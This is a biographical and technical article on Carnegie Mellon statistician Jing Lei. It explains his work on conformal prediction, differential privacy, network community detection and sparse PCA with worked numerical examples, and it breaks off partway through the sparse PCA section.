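# Jing Lei: Career and Statistical Research

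## Career, honours and the basic idea of conformal prediction

Jing Lei is a statistician and professor in the Department of Statistics & Data Science at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. His best-known work is on conformal prediction, a way to attach an error guarantee to the output of any prediction method. With Larry Wasserman, Alessandro Rinaldo and others, he helped bring it into mainstream statistics from a small group in machine learning. He has also written on data privacy, finding communities in networks, and cross-validation, which judges a model by its errors on data not used to fit it. Another of his topics is sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA), which reduces many measured variables to a few combinations that each use only some of them.

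In his biography on Carnegie Mellon University's *Jing Lei* page, Lei describes part of his research as analysing the statistical properties of popular methods from machine learning and engineering. He also describes working out the statistical meaning of ideas from neighbouring fields, including data privacy and conformal prediction.

### From weather forecasting to data privacy

Lei finished his PhD in statistics at the University of California, Berkeley, in May 2010, under the theoretical statistician Peter Bickel. His thesis, *Non-linear Filtering for State Space Models*, deals with systems whose true state is not observed directly. Filtering means estimating the current state of such a system from all the measurements so far. The standard example is the atmosphere, which changes from hour to hour and which weather stations and satellites measure only partially and with noise.

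Geophysicists often use the ensemble Kalman filter to update forecasts with new measurements. They run a collection of simulated atmospheres forward in time, then shift each one towards the measurements by a linear formula. The formula is right if all the distributions involved are Gaussian (bell-shaped), but in real weather they may not be. Lei compared how well two common versions of the filter hold up when the Gaussian assumption fails. He then identified the source of the filter's bias and proposed a less biased replacement, the non-linear ensemble adjustment filter, which he tested in simulations on two test systems common in weather research.

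The last part of the thesis is pure theory about particle filters, which also carry a collection of simulated states but weight each one by how well it fits the measurements. Some earlier proofs that these filters converge on the right answer relied on conditions that hold only if the state stays within a bounded region, and others gave no rate of convergence or measured distance in a weak sense. Lei supplied conditions that a user can check, mostly about how the process behaves in its extremes, and derived explicit rates from them.

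Forecasters heard about the work early. Lei spoke at the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Boulder in December 2007 and again in February 2010, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Seminar and conference talks*. That June, Bickel (2010) presented the new filter there in *Particle Filters and EnsKF* as a compromise between particle filters and the ensemble Kalman filter. The subject is far from conformal prediction, but both raise a similar question about how much a user can trust a method without the usual assumption about the distribution.

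In 2009, while still at Berkeley, Lei published a paper with the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork on differential privacy, a guarantee that a published result has nearly the same distribution whether or not any one person's data are included. After Berkeley he spent a year at Google as a statistician. In 2011 he joined Carnegie Mellon, a move that the 2009 paper helps to explain.

Lei gives his first post at Carnegie Mellon University as "visiting research scientist". Stephen Fienberg, a statistician there with a long interest in confidential data, described him as a post-doc whom the department had hired for a privacy project. The two descriptions are compatible. The papers listed on Lei's university site are also consistent with a privacy project. They include one on private estimation in 2011 and three on privacy with Fienberg and others between 2016 and 2018.

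The first course Lei lists teaching, in spring 2012, covered hidden Markov and state space models, the area of his thesis. He held a junior faculty position in early 2016 and was a full professor by 2024.

### Honours and offices

Lei's first prize came in 2012, when AISTATS, the conference on artificial intelligence and statistics, gave its best paper award to Lei and Vincent Vu for a paper on sparse PCA. The paper studies how accurately anyone can estimate sparse components when the data have very many variables.

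In February 2016 the US National Science Foundation awarded Lei a CAREER grant of $400,000 over five years. The grant supports junior faculty in both research and teaching, and Carnegie Mellon University's *Two Statistics Professors Earn NSF CAREER Awards* (2016) describes it as the foundation's most prestigious award of that kind. The other professor to earn one was Ryan Tibshirani, who was then working with Lei on conformal prediction for regression.

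That summer the American Statistical Association (2016) gave Lei its Noether Young Scholar Award for early-career contributions to nonparametric statistics, in which statisticians try not to assume that data follow a formula with a few unknown numbers. The association has since renamed the prize the Early Career Scholar Award. Under the current rules in the association's *Gottfried E. Noether Awards*, candidates must be under 35 and within eight years of their PhD, and the winner receives $2,500 and gives a lecture at the Joint Statistical Meetings, the profession's big annual conference.

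Lei became a Fellow of the Institute of Mathematical Statistics in 2021. Fellowship recognises distinction in statistics or probability research, or leadership that has profoundly influenced the field (International Chinese Statistical Association, *Congratulations to the 2022 Class of IMS Fellows*, 2022). His citation lists contributions to conformal prediction, sparse PCA, networks, cross-validation, privacy and optimal transport (the mathematics of finding the most efficient way to move one distribution onto another), as well as applied work on autism and on RNA sequencing data from tissue and single cells (Institute of Mathematical Statistics, *Congratulations to the 2021 Class of IMS Fellows!*, 2021).

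Lei next won the Leo Breiman Junior Award, though sources disagree about the year. The biography that accompanies his *Uncertainty Quantification with Nonparametric and Black-Box Models* gives 2023, while the American Statistical Association's *Leo Breiman Award* page lists him under 2022, together with Ali Shojaie of the University of Washington. The dates probably differ because the 2022 award came with an invitation to lecture in 2023, as the University of Washington's *Ali Shojaie selected for 2022 Leo Breiman Award* reports. The award recognizes theoretical or methodological contributions to machine learning or computational statistics that have had a sustained effect on practice. It is named after the statistician who developed random forests.

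Lei gave a Medallion Lecture in Portland, Oregon, on August 6, 2024. The Institute of Mathematical Statistics invites researchers who have made significant contributions to their area to give these lectures. Lei spoke on drawing reliable conclusions with black-box models, which are prediction methods that the statistician uses only through their inputs and outputs.

Lei is an associate editor of three of the field's main journals. According to his Carnegie Mellon University home page, he joined the *Annals of Statistics* in 2019, the *Journal of the American Statistical Association* in 2020 and Series B of the *Journal of the Royal Statistical Society* in 2024. He was also an associate editor of the *Journal of the Korean Statistical Society* (2012–2016) and *Statistica Sinica* (2017–2020). On the same page, he announces a new monograph on the theory of cross-validation.

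Lei has also led the American Statistical Association's section on statistical learning and data science, which has close to 3,000 members. He is its past chair for 2026, according to the association's *SLDS Newsletter* (2026), and the current chair is Jun Yan of the University of Connecticut. They co-chair the organising committee for the section's conference, scheduled for November 1–3, 2026, in Brooklyn. The section started the conference in 2016 as a meeting every two years, but the pandemic disrupted the schedule, and the section revived it in 2024. The programme committee received more than 100 proposals for invited sessions for 2026, and the section asked the hotel for more space.

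### The people he works with

Few of Lei's papers are solo efforts, and four collaborators recur throughout his career.

Larry Wasserman, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon, is Lei's main collaborator on conformal prediction. They wrote their first paper on it with the epidemiologist and statistician James Robins. Wasserman co-authored six of the 51 theory and methodology articles that Lei selected for his publication list, including one that uses classifiers to search for new particles in physics data.

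Alessandro Rinaldo, now at the University of Texas at Austin, worked with Lei on conformal prediction and networks. They proved that a popular method for finding communities in networks gives the right answer under a standard random model.

Ryan Tibshirani co-wrote the 2018 paper on conformal prediction for regression with Lei, Alessandro Rinaldo, Larry Wasserman and Max G'Sell, and wrote its accompanying software package. He and Lei later worked with Natalia Oliveira on how to estimate a model's test error without bias.

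Lei's link to genetics is Kathryn Roeder, who took her first degree in wildlife resources and her doctorate in statistics. She has been at Carnegie Mellon since 1994 and lists election to the National Academy of Sciences in 2019 among her honours. She and Lei have looked for genes that contribute to autism and schizophrenia, and have built methods for single-cell RNA sequencing, which measures gene activity one cell at a time. She co-wrote ten of the 51 selected articles, more than any other co-author.

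### How conformal prediction works

Lei gave his first listed talk on distribution-free prediction sets in July 2012, at a meeting for new researchers in San Diego. In spring 2020, while visiting the University of Cambridge, he gave a four-part lecture course on conformal prediction and related topics.

Most prediction methods return one number, such as a delivery time of 50 minutes, but a customer may also want to know how far off it could be. A prediction set is a set of values, often an interval, meant to contain the future outcome with a stated probability. Its coverage is the probability that it actually does, so an interval with 90% coverage misses the outcome one time in ten on average.

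The standard way to calculate a 90% prediction interval is to assume a distribution for the errors, usually the Gaussian, and derive the interval's width from it. If the assumption is wrong, the true coverage may be far from 90%. From the late 1990s on, Vladimir Vovk, with Alexander Gammerman, Glenn Shafer and other colleagues, developed a method that avoids this assumption, which they called conformal prediction. It ranks how well each candidate value for the new outcome fits with the data already seen. The prediction set contains all candidates except those that would rank among the worst fits.

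Conformal prediction still assumes that the data are exchangeable, which means that shuffling their order does not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable. So are names drawn from a hat without replacement, even though each draw affects the next. Daily temperatures from January to June are not exchangeable, at least north of the tropics, because they tend to rise as summer approaches.

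The simplest version uses the errors of an already fitted model. In a delivery example, the absolute error is the difference between predicted and actual time, ignoring its sign, and it is calculated for 19 past deliveries that were not used in the fitting. The error for a new, twentieth delivery is unknown, but if the 20 deliveries are exchangeable and no errors are tied, it has a 1 in 20 chance of holding each rank from smallest to largest. It therefore has an 18 in 20, or 90%, chance of being among the 18 smallest.

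The 19 old errors are enough to set the interval, even though nobody has seen the new error yet. The new error is among the 18 smallest of all 20 exactly when it is no larger than the 18th smallest of the old ones. If that old error is 6 minutes and the model predicts 50 minutes for the new order, the interval runs from 44 to 56 minutes and contains the actual delivery time with a probability of 90%. Ties between errors can only raise that probability.

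In general, with n past errors and a target coverage of 1 − α, the method uses the k-th smallest error, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up to a whole number. In the example, k is 0.9 × 20 = 18. If there are no ties, the coverage is exactly k/(n + 1), which is at least the target and less than 1/(n + 1) above it.

The "+ 1" counts the new case, and leaving it out lowers coverage. With 20 past errors, taking 90% of 20 would select the 18th smallest error and give a coverage of 18/21, about 86%. The correct rule takes 90% of 21, which is 18.9, and rounds up to select the 19th smallest error. Coverage is then 19/21, a little over 90%.

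With too few past errors, the method cannot give a finite interval. For a 90% interval based on 8 errors, 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, which rounds up to 9, but there is no ninth smallest of eight numbers. The method therefore sets the bound to infinity, and the interval contains every possible value. This is useless to the customer but correct, because even the largest of the 8 errors would give a coverage of only 8/9, just under 89%, and the data cannot support a finite 90% bound without further assumptions. A finite interval needs at least 9 errors at the 90% level, 19 at 95% and 99 at 99%.

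The 90% guarantee holds however the model works and however accurate it is. A less accurate model has larger errors, which make its intervals wider, but they still reach 90%. Statisticians call the guarantee distribution-free because it also holds whatever the shape of the error distribution. In the delivery example, the largest of the 19 errors could be 13 minutes or 13 days, and the interval would still run from 44 to 56.

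The 90% is an average in two respects. First, it averages over the past cases that happened to be available. If the errors are independent draws from one continuous distribution, the share of future cases covered by a bound from 19 errors follows a Beta(18, 2) distribution, with a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of between 6 and 7 percentage points. About one time in twelve, a set of 19 errors produces a bound that covers less than 80% of future cases. With 999 past errors, the standard deviation falls to about one percentage point.

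The other problem is that the 90% averages over easy and hard cases, and more data of the same kind do not fix this. Suppose four in five deliveries go to nearby addresses, where the interval succeeds 95% of the time, and the fifth goes across town, where it succeeds 70% of the time. Overall coverage is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%, as promised, but coverage across town is well below that. Statisticians call the overall figure marginal coverage. Conditional coverage is the stronger property of reaching 90% at each value of the inputs, and the rank argument does not guarantee it.

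## Prediction sets that hold for any distribution

The rank argument also doesn't determine how large the set will be, and a poor way of scoring candidate values can make it too large to use. Lei and his co-authors worked out how small the sets can be, and how much stronger the guarantee can be than one that holds only on average.

### Ranking points by density

*Efficient Nonparametric Conformal Prediction Regions* (Lei, Robins and Wasserman, 2011) starts with the simplest case, in which there are no inputs to predict from. For example, a factory might measure the length and weight of each item it makes and want a region that will contain the next item's measurements with 90% probability. An item outside the region would be worth inspecting.

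If the factory knew the probability density, which measures how concentrated items are at each combination of length and weight, the smallest such region would be all the points where the density exceeds some cut-off. In practice, the factory has to estimate the density. The authors use a kernel density estimate, which puts a small bump on every data point and averages the bumps. The width of the bumps is called the bandwidth.

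To test a candidate location, the method adds it to the data as if it were the next item and re-estimates the density. It then ranks all the points, including the candidate, by their estimated density. With 199 past items and a 90% target, the method rejects the candidate if it is among the 19 lowest of the 200 points. The real next item is equally likely to hold any rank, so the method rejects it at most 9.5% of the time. The density estimate has to include the candidate, because otherwise each past item would raise the estimated density at its own location but the candidate would not.

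This is a costly search, because each candidate needs its own density estimate and there are infinitely many candidates. The paper's "sandwiching lemma" replaces it with a simple cut-off. Adding a candidate only adds one bump of known height and slightly shrinks the rest, so the factory can estimate the density once, from the original data, and note the 20th lowest value among its 199 items. Any location with at least that density passes the test, because its own bump raises it at least as much as it raises any other point. A location fails if its density is below

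20th lowest density − ψ/(nhᵈ),

where n is the number of items, h the bandwidth, d the number of measurements per item and ψ the gap between the highest and lowest values of the bump function. Below that line, even the most helpful bump cannot lift the candidate past enough of the other points.

The conformal region therefore lies between two sets that are easy to compute. The outer set contains the conformal region, so its coverage is at least as high. The lower cut-off is necessary. In 1,000 simulations with 200 points each, the outer set covered 90.0% of new points and the inner set only 88.2%.

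The authors distinguish validity, which means having the stated coverage, from efficiency, which means being close to the smallest possible region. Validity requires only independent draws from one distribution, so it holds for any bandwidth and even for distributions without a density. Efficiency requires a smooth density that is neither too flat nor too steep near the cut-off. In the same simulations, the ideal region had an area of 28.0, while the conformal region averaged 34.3 with 200 points and 31.1 with 1,000.

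Efficiency also falls as the number of measurements per item, d, grows. In the most common case, the volume by which the region differs from the ideal one shrinks roughly like (log n/n) to the power 1/(d + 2), where n is the number of observations. Increasing n from 1,000 to a million divides that quantity by about 8 when d is 1, but by less than 2 when d is 10.

### Why nobody can promise coverage at every input

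Lei and Wasserman (2014), in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands*, extended prediction sets to problems with inputs and used a small example to show why overall coverage is not enough. Suppose the input and the outcome are independent and both standard Gaussian. The input carries no information about the outcome, so the best 90% interval runs from −1.64 to 1.64 whatever the input. But the smallest region that contains 90% of the input–outcome pairs is a disc centred at the origin with a radius of about 2.15. This disc covers almost 97% of outcomes when the input is 0, and none when the input is more than about 2.15 from 0.

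Lei and Wasserman proved that, when the input is continuous, no useful method can guarantee 90% coverage at every input value for every distribution.

To see why, suppose a method has this property and we apply it to 1,000 observations. If a range of inputs is so narrow that a new case has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of landing in it, about 99% of samples will have no cases from that range. Now suppose the distribution changes only inside that range, so that outcomes there are spread evenly between minus one million and one million. To cover 90% of them, the method's intervals there must average at least 1.8 million in length.

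But a sample with no cases from the range can't be used to tell which of the two distributions it came from. The method must therefore produce nearly the same enormous intervals under the original distribution, where outcomes may never go beyond 10. The same argument works for any number in place of one million and for ever narrower ranges, so the average length near that input must be infinite. The exceptions are input values that have positive probability, such as the answer to a yes/no question, because cases with exactly that value accumulate in the sample.

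Lei and Wasserman's remedy is to group the inputs into bins, where cases can accumulate, and do a separate conformal calculation in each bin to give it 90% coverage. This coverage is still an average over the cases in the bin. Narrower bins bring it closer to conditional coverage but leave fewer cases for each calculation. If the distribution varies smoothly with the input, the bins can shrink as the data grow. Lei and Wasserman proved that the band then approaches the ideal one as fast as any method can guarantee.

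Lei and Wasserman tried this on a textbook dataset of about 400 cars, predicting miles per gallon from horsepower. The textbook converts miles per gallon to gallons per mile before fitting a linear regression, which makes the relationship roughly linear. The regression's 90% band has about the right coverage overall, but it is too wide for cars with low horsepower and too narrow for cars with high horsepower. Lei and Wasserman divided the cars into eight bins of about 50 each and got a band that follows the changing spread without the conversion. They judged this from a plot and did not report coverage for each bin. With 50 bins of eight cars, the method could not have given a finite 90% interval.

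Barber, Candès and colleagues (2020) looked for a middle ground in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*. In their example, a doctor tells patients how far a drug is likely to lower their blood pressure. The authors considered requiring 95% coverage in every group containing at least a tenth of the patients.

A crude way to achieve this is to give everyone a 99.5% interval. These intervals miss only 0.5% of patients, so even if all the misses fell in one group of that minimum size, its coverage would be 95%. Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do essentially better, because "every group" includes arbitrary collections of patients with nothing in common. If the doctor cares only about groups of similar patients, useful guarantees are possible, with a trade-off that depends on how complex the collection of groups is. Lei and Wasserman's bins are a simple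 example of such groups.

### Regression with any fitting method

Density estimates and bins do not work well with hundreds of inputs. In *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (2018), Lei, G'Sell and colleagues instead score a value by its distance from a regression model's prediction. They allow any model whose fit does not depend on the order of the data.

In full conformal prediction, the statistician adds the new case to the data with a trial outcome, refits the model and ranks the new case's absolute error among all the errors. The trial outcome stays in the prediction set unless its error is among the largest. The statistician repeats this for every trial outcome and every new case.

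Split conformal prediction fits the model only once, on a random half of the n observations. The model's absolute errors on the other half then set the width of the interval by the same rule as in the delivery example, with n/2 errors instead of 19.

If there are no ties between errors, coverage has bounds on both sides:

- Full: 1 − α ≤ coverage ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)
- Split: 1 − α ≤ coverage ≤ 1 − α + 2/(n + 2)

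The lower bound on coverage for full conformal prediction goes back to Vovk, and the upper bound was new. With 500 observations and a 90% target, coverage is at most 90.2% for the full method and 90.4% for the split method, so neither meets its guarantee by covering far more than the target.

The group then compared the methods in simulations. The table shows the results for 500 observations and 490 variables, averaged over 50 repetitions. The true relationship was linear and the noise was Gaussian, which should suit the classical intervals.

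| Method | Ordinary regression: length | Coverage | Ridge regression: length | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full conformal | 8.1 | 90.3% | 3.35 | 90.3% |
| Split conformal | not possible | not possible | 3.38 | 90.7% |
| Classical | 24.2 | 86.7% | 23.8 | 100% |

With ordinary regression, the classical intervals were three times as long as the full conformal ones. They also had lower coverage, but this is weaker evidence because the two coverage figures have standard errors of 1.3 and 1.8 percentage points. Split conformal prediction could not run because 250 observations are too few to determine 490 coefficients.

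Ridge regression avoids that problem by shrinking the coefficients towards zero. Even someone who knew the true model would need an interval of length 3.29, and both conformal methods came close to that length. The split version took about a thousandth of the computing time.

The classical method does better when its assumptions hold and there are few variables. With 100 observations and 10 variables, its intervals were slightly shorter than the full conformal ones (3.48 versus 3.53). When the group made extreme errors common and let the size of the errors depend on the inputs, the classical intervals averaged 33.9 in length and the full conformal ones 20.6, and only the conformal ones stayed close to 90% coverage.

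As with density ranking, short intervals need assumptions that coverage does not. If the noise is symmetric and has the same distribution at every input, and the model converges on the true relationship as data accumulate, split conformal intervals approach the shortest possible length and their coverage approaches 90% at nearly every input. Full conformal intervals also need the fitted model to be stable, meaning that it barely changes when a single outcome does.

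The paper also introduces LOCO (leave one covariate out), which measures a variable's importance by refitting the model without it and checking how much the prediction errors grow on new data. In a simulation with 500 variables, the fitting method selected 17, and LOCO's intervals for the growth in error were well above zero for the five that mattered and close to zero for the other 12.

### Objections and replies

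Average coverage of 90% does little to help people for whom the intervals usually fail. Lei and colleagues argued that this should not count against conformal prediction, because a good model gives near-optimal sets and a bad one still gives average coverage. Both points are true, but users cannot tell from the coverage guarantee whether their model is good.

The group also proposed dividing each error by an estimate of the typical error at that input, so that intervals widen where outcomes are noisy. In a simulation where noise grew along the input, this cut the average interval length from 1.25 to 1.11 and kept coverage near 90% across the whole range. Ordinary split conformal intervals covered the outcome too often at one end of the range and too rarely at the other.

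Angelopoulos and Bates (2022), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, often prefer to start from quantile regression. For a 90% interval, the model estimates the 5th and 95th percentiles of the outcome at each input, and a conformal step then moves both ends out or in by the same amount. This makes coverage more even across inputs in practice, but the distribution-free guarantee still holds only on average. Tudor, Kurowicka and colleagues (September 2026), in *Retrieving predictive densities from conformal predictive distributions*, still described conditional coverage as impossible without further assumptions.

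The drawback of splitting is that the model learns from only half the data. In the regression simulations, split intervals were about 9% longer than full ones with 100 observations and 10 variables, but only 1% longer with 500 observations and ridge regression. Combining several random splits does not solve the problem, because each interval then needs higher coverage to preserve the overall guarantee. Lei and colleagues proved that, under fairly general conditions, the combined interval is wider than one from a single split.

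Other researchers have found better compromises. Angelopoulos and Bates point to cross-conformal prediction, CV+ and jackknife+, which fit several models, though far fewer than full conformal prediction, and use every observation for both fitting and ranking. Tudor and colleagues still used the split version throughout their 2026 paper, and its simplicity is probably worth the small loss when there is plenty of data.

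A changing population is harder to handle because the rank argument fails when new cases no longer resemble old ones. Angelopoulos and Bates show this with temperature forecasts, using data that shift partway through to a period the model has never seen. Ordinary conformal intervals covered too few of the temperatures. Intervals based only on recent errors did better and recovered quickly after the change.

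The authors could not give a formal coverage bound for this example because nobody can measure how much the distribution changes from one observation to the next. Tudor and colleagues list relaxing exchangeability as a separate line of research. Lei has worked on the related problem of comparing two populations, using a conformal test.

### Credit, and another Lei

Angelopoulos and Bates write that Lei, Wasserman and colleagues popularised conformal prediction in the United States, and they call the group's regression framework "seminal". They add that Vovk remembers Wasserman's involvement as a landmark in the field's history. In *Conformal Prediction* (2020), Zeni, Fontana and Vantini credit the group with proving that the intervals do not contain the true value much more often than intended, and they use Lei's notation rather than Vovk's.

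Harris Papadopoulos, Vovk and others had developed split conformal prediction by 2002, as Lei and colleagues acknowledged, although Tudor and colleagues cite the regression paper for it. Barber and colleagues credit the impossibility result to a 2012 paper by Vovk as well as to Lei and Wasserman.

*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that extends split conformal prediction from controlling the chance of missing an outcome to controlling other losses, such as the share of correct labels that a set leaves out. The method keeps the expected loss below a chosen limit, provided that the loss moves in only one direction as the sets grow. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) and *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) deal with losses that lack this property.

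The Lei who co-wrote the 2024 paper is Lihua Lei, an assistant professor of economics at Stanford. He is easy to confuse with Jing Lei because he also has a PhD in statistics from Berkeley, which he received in 2019, according to Stanford GSB's *Lihua Lei* page.

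## Research on data privacy, networks and high-dimensional data

The methods in Lei's 2009 paper with Cynthia Dwork preserve privacy for any dataset, but their accuracy depends on the distribution behind the data. The guarantees in his later work on conformal prediction differ in a similar way. In his papers on networks and sparse PCA, also published after 2009, Lei assumed more about how the data arose and proved how well a method can recover their hidden structure under those assumptions.

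### A private median

Dwork and Lei (2009), in *Differential Privacy and Robust Statistics*, use a precise form of differential privacy. For any two datasets that differ in one person's data, and any set S of possible results, it requires that

P(result in S, first dataset) ≤ e^ε × P(result in S, second dataset) + δ.

A smaller ε gives a stronger guarantee. At ε = 0.1, one person's data can change the probability of a result by a factor of at most 1.11, compared with about 2.7 at ε = 1. The other number, δ, is tiny and allows for rare failures.

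The standard way to meet this condition is to add random noise to the answer. The noise has an average size of Δ/ε, where Δ is the most that one person's data could change the answer in any possible dataset. This works well for a count, which one person's data changes by at most 1.

Scaling the noise to the worst case makes a private median useless. Zhao (2021), in *Lecture 13*, gives the worst case as a dataset in which just over half the values are zero and the rest are the maximum. Suppose incomes can range from zero to $10 million, 501 people earn nothing and 500 earn the maximum. The median is zero, but if one of the 501 switches to the maximum, it jumps to $10 million. At ε = 1, the noise must therefore average $10 million in size, even in a town where no one person could move the median by more than a few dollars. If incomes have no upper limit, no finite amount of noise is enough.

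If the noise is fitted to the dataset at hand, the amount of noise can itself reveal information about individuals. Suppose 502 people earn nothing and 499 earn the maximum. No single change can move the median, so the method would add no noise and publish exactly zero. If one person's income were changed to give the previous dataset, the published figure would typically be off by millions of dollars. Anyone who saw the figure could tell which of the two datasets it came from.

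Dwork and Lei took their solution from robust statistics, the study of estimates that a few wild data points cannot move far. On most realistic datasets, one person has little effect on the median. Their procedure, propose-test-release, checks privately that this is true before it publishes anything:

1. **Propose.** Make a private estimate of how spread out the data are, and cut the number line into bins that are much narrower than this spread.
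2. **Test.** Work out how many people's data would have to change to push the median out of its bin, and add a little noise to that count. If the noisy count is too low, try again with the bins shifted by half a width. If it is still too low, give no answer.
3. **Release.** If the data pass, publish the median with noise in proportion to the width of the bins.

The test reveals little because one person can change the count by at most 1, so a small amount of noise hides anyone's influence on it.

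Suppose a city has a million incomes, with a median of $50,000 and the middle half spread evenly between $30,000 and $70,000. The procedure divides the spread of that half, $40,000, by 100, the cube root of the number of people. If the private estimate of the spread is accurate, the bins are $400 wide. One bin starts at exactly $50,000, so a single change could push the median out of it, and the first test will almost certainly fail. After the shift, the median lies in the middle of a bin that runs from $49,800 to $50,200.

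*Beyond Global Sensitivity via Inverse Sensitivity* explains that changing k incomes moves the median by at most k places in the sorted list. Moving the median by $200 would take about 2,500 changes. The data pass easily because the passing mark is about 193, the square of the natural logarithm of the number of people, plus 2.

Because the procedure has several noisy steps, its overall ε is six times that of a single step. For an overall ε of 1, the noise in the published median averages $2,400, compared with $10 million under the worst-case rule. If one person could push a dataset's median out of its bin, the chance of that dataset passing a given test would be less than 1 in 100 trillion.

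The procedure needs a lot of data, however. With 1,000 people, the bins would be $4,000 wide, and about 25 changes to the data would move the median out of its bin. The test requires about 50, so the procedure would almost always end without an answer.

Dwork and Lei proved that the chance that the algorithm gives no answer falls faster than any inverse power of the number of people, and that the published median converges on the true one. Both results assume that the data are independent draws from a distribution with positive density at the median and the quartiles. They also defended the refusals, arguing that a statistic one person can change drastically may not be informative about the dataset anyway. In a longer draft with the same title, Dwork and Lei (2008) described their algorithm as the first private algorithm for the median that doesn't need to know the range of the data in advance.

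An earlier method, from *Smooth Sensitivity and Sampling in Private Data Analysis* by Nissim, Raskhodnikova and Smith, also fits the noise to the dataset and always gives an answer. But Dwork and Lei pointed out that a single extreme outlier can make the noise enormous, even when no one person's data can change the median.

They also used the private median in a simple method for fitting a line. The method pairs the data points at random, finds the line through each pair, and publishes private medians of the slopes and intercepts. They made a more sophisticated regression method private too, but its computing time grows like n to the power p + 1, where n is the number of observations and p the number of coefficients. With three coefficients and 1,000 observations, it takes on the order of a trillion steps.

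Later researchers extended the link between robustness and privacy. According to Northeastern University's *From Robustness to Privacy and Back*, Dwork and Lei gave a general way to turn robust algorithms into private ones, but all such general methods had larger errors than necessary. The paper gives the first general conversion that achieves privacy with δ = 0.

### Finding communities in networks

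In *Consistency of spectral clustering in stochastic block models*, Lei and Rinaldo (2013) studied how many links a network needs before a simple algorithm can find its communities. In a stochastic block model, the chance of a link between two nodes depends only on their communities.

Suppose two schools have 500 pupils each. Two pupils have a 5% chance of being friends if they attend the same school and a 1% chance if they don't, so each pupil has about 30 friends on average. An analyst knows who is friends with whom but not who goes to which school. The friendships form a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix with a 1 for every pair of friends and a 0 everywhere else.

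Spectral clustering starts by computing the K leading eigenvectors of this matrix, where K is the number of communities. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, one for each node, that is only rescaled when multiplied by the matrix. The scaling factor is its eigenvalue, and the leading eigenvectors are those whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value. Each node's coordinates are its K numbers, one from each eigenvector. The algorithm then sorts the nodes into K groups with k-means, which chooses K centres that leave the nodes as close as possible to their nearest centre.

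The reason this works is easier to see if every 0 and 1 is replaced with the probability of a link. All pupils at the same school then have identical rows. In this average matrix, the first eigenvector gives every pupil the value 0.032, and the second gives 0.032 to pupils at one school and −0.032 to pupils at the other. The 1,000 pupils therefore sit at two points, one for each school, and are easy to separate. The two eigenvalues are 30 and 20.

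The real matrix differs from the average one by random noise. In this example, the noise is about 11 on the same scale as the eigenvalues. That is well below the second eigenvalue of 20, so the two points blur into two clouds that remain easy to tell apart. If the probability of a friendship between schools rose to 4%, the second eigenvalue would drop to 5, the noise would grow to about 13, and the clouds would merge.

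Lei and Rinaldo turned this comparison into a theorem. Let d be the number of nodes, n, times the highest link probability, so d is 50 in the example. They proved that if d is at least log n, the noise is very likely at most a constant times √d. The eigenvalues that separate the communities grow in proportion to d, so the ratio of the noise to these eigenvalues shrinks like 1/√d.

The eigenvectors can shift only in proportion to this ratio. For k-means to misplace a node, the node's fitted centre must be far from its true position, and the total squared shift limits how many nodes this can happen to. For K communities of similar size, the result is

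share of nodes misplaced ≤ C × K²/(λ²d),

with a probability of at least 1 − 1/n. In the school example, λ is the relative gap between the two link probabilities. It is 0.8 when they are 5% and 1%, and 0.2 when they are 5% and 4%, which makes the bound 16 times larger.

The difficult part of the proof was bounding the noise by √d. A standard inequality for random matrices gives only √(d log n), which equals d when d is log n. The noise could then be as large as the signal, and the proof would fail. Lei and Rinaldo removed the extra factor with a combinatorial argument that builds on Feige and Ofek's work on random graphs.

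The theorem applies to much sparser networks than earlier results for the same kind of algorithm. An analysis by Rohe, Chatterjee and Yu required d to be of order n/log n. In a network of a million nodes, ignoring constants, that means about 72,000 links per node, compared with 14 for Lei and Rinaldo. Some other methods could handle even sparser networks, but they required either very heavy computation or a good starting guess. If d stays fixed as the network grows, no method can make the share of misplaced nodes approach zero.

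Because C has no stated value, the bound describes how errors shrink but does not predict their number in a particular network. At the lowest density allowed, errors may shrink very slowly, since going from a thousand nodes to a million only halves the bound.

The theorem also allows some errors no matter how large the network is. *Strong Consistency of Spectral Clustering for Stochastic Block Models* (2017) studies the stronger goal of placing every node correctly with probability approaching one.

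In the basic model, all members of a community have the same expected number of links, but in real networks some people are far more popular than others. Lei and Rinaldo extended their result to a model in which each node has its own level of popularity. Popularity changes how far a node's point lies from the origin but not its direction, so they rescale all the points to the same distance before grouping them. The bound for this model is weaker, shrinking like 1/√d rather than 1/d. In both models, the analyst has to know K, and Lei later worked on choosing it by cross-validation.

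Their theorem also covers the planted clique problem, where the task is to find a group whose members are all linked to one another in a network where every other pair has a 50% chance of a link. Spectral clustering finds the group if it has more than a constant times √n members, where n is the number of nodes in the network. At the time, no known fast algorithm could find much smaller groups, and this apparent barrier also matters for sparse PCA.

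### Principal components with too many variables

Principal component analysis also uses leading eigenvectors, but of the covariance matrix, which records how each pair of variables varies together. These eigenvectors give the combinations of variables that capture the most variation.

The method becomes unreliable when there are about as many variables as observations, or more. Suppose we have 100 observations of 200 unrelated variables, each with a variance of 1. No combination of them really varies more than another, but the leading component in the sample will have a variance of about 5.8, because with so many directions to choose from, some look important by chance. A real component with a variance of 2 would be lost among them. Genetic data often have this shape, and Lei lists "multi-omics" data, which combine several kinds of molecular measurement, among his applications on his Carnegie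 Mellon University home page.

Sparse PCA assumes that only a few of the variables matter. Lei and Vincent Vu's prize-winning 2012 paper dealt only with the leading component. Their *Minimax sparse principal subspace estimation in high dimensions* (2012) covers several components at once. It estimates the subspace that the components span, such as a plane for two components, rather than each component separately, because if two components have equal variance, any pair of perpendicular axes in their plane describes the data equally well.

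Sparsity is harder to define for a subspace than for a single axis, because rotating a subspace's axes can turn one that uses few variables into one that uses many. Vu and Lei therefore gave two definitions. In a row-sparse subspace, every choice of axes uses only the same small set of variables. In a column-sparse subspace, at least one choice of axes uses few variables per axis, but the variables may differ from axis to axis.

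For row-sparse subspaces, they found the best possible accuracy up to a constant factor. If s of the p variables matter and the subspace has d dimensions, the squared error is of the order of

s × (d + log p) × σ²/n.

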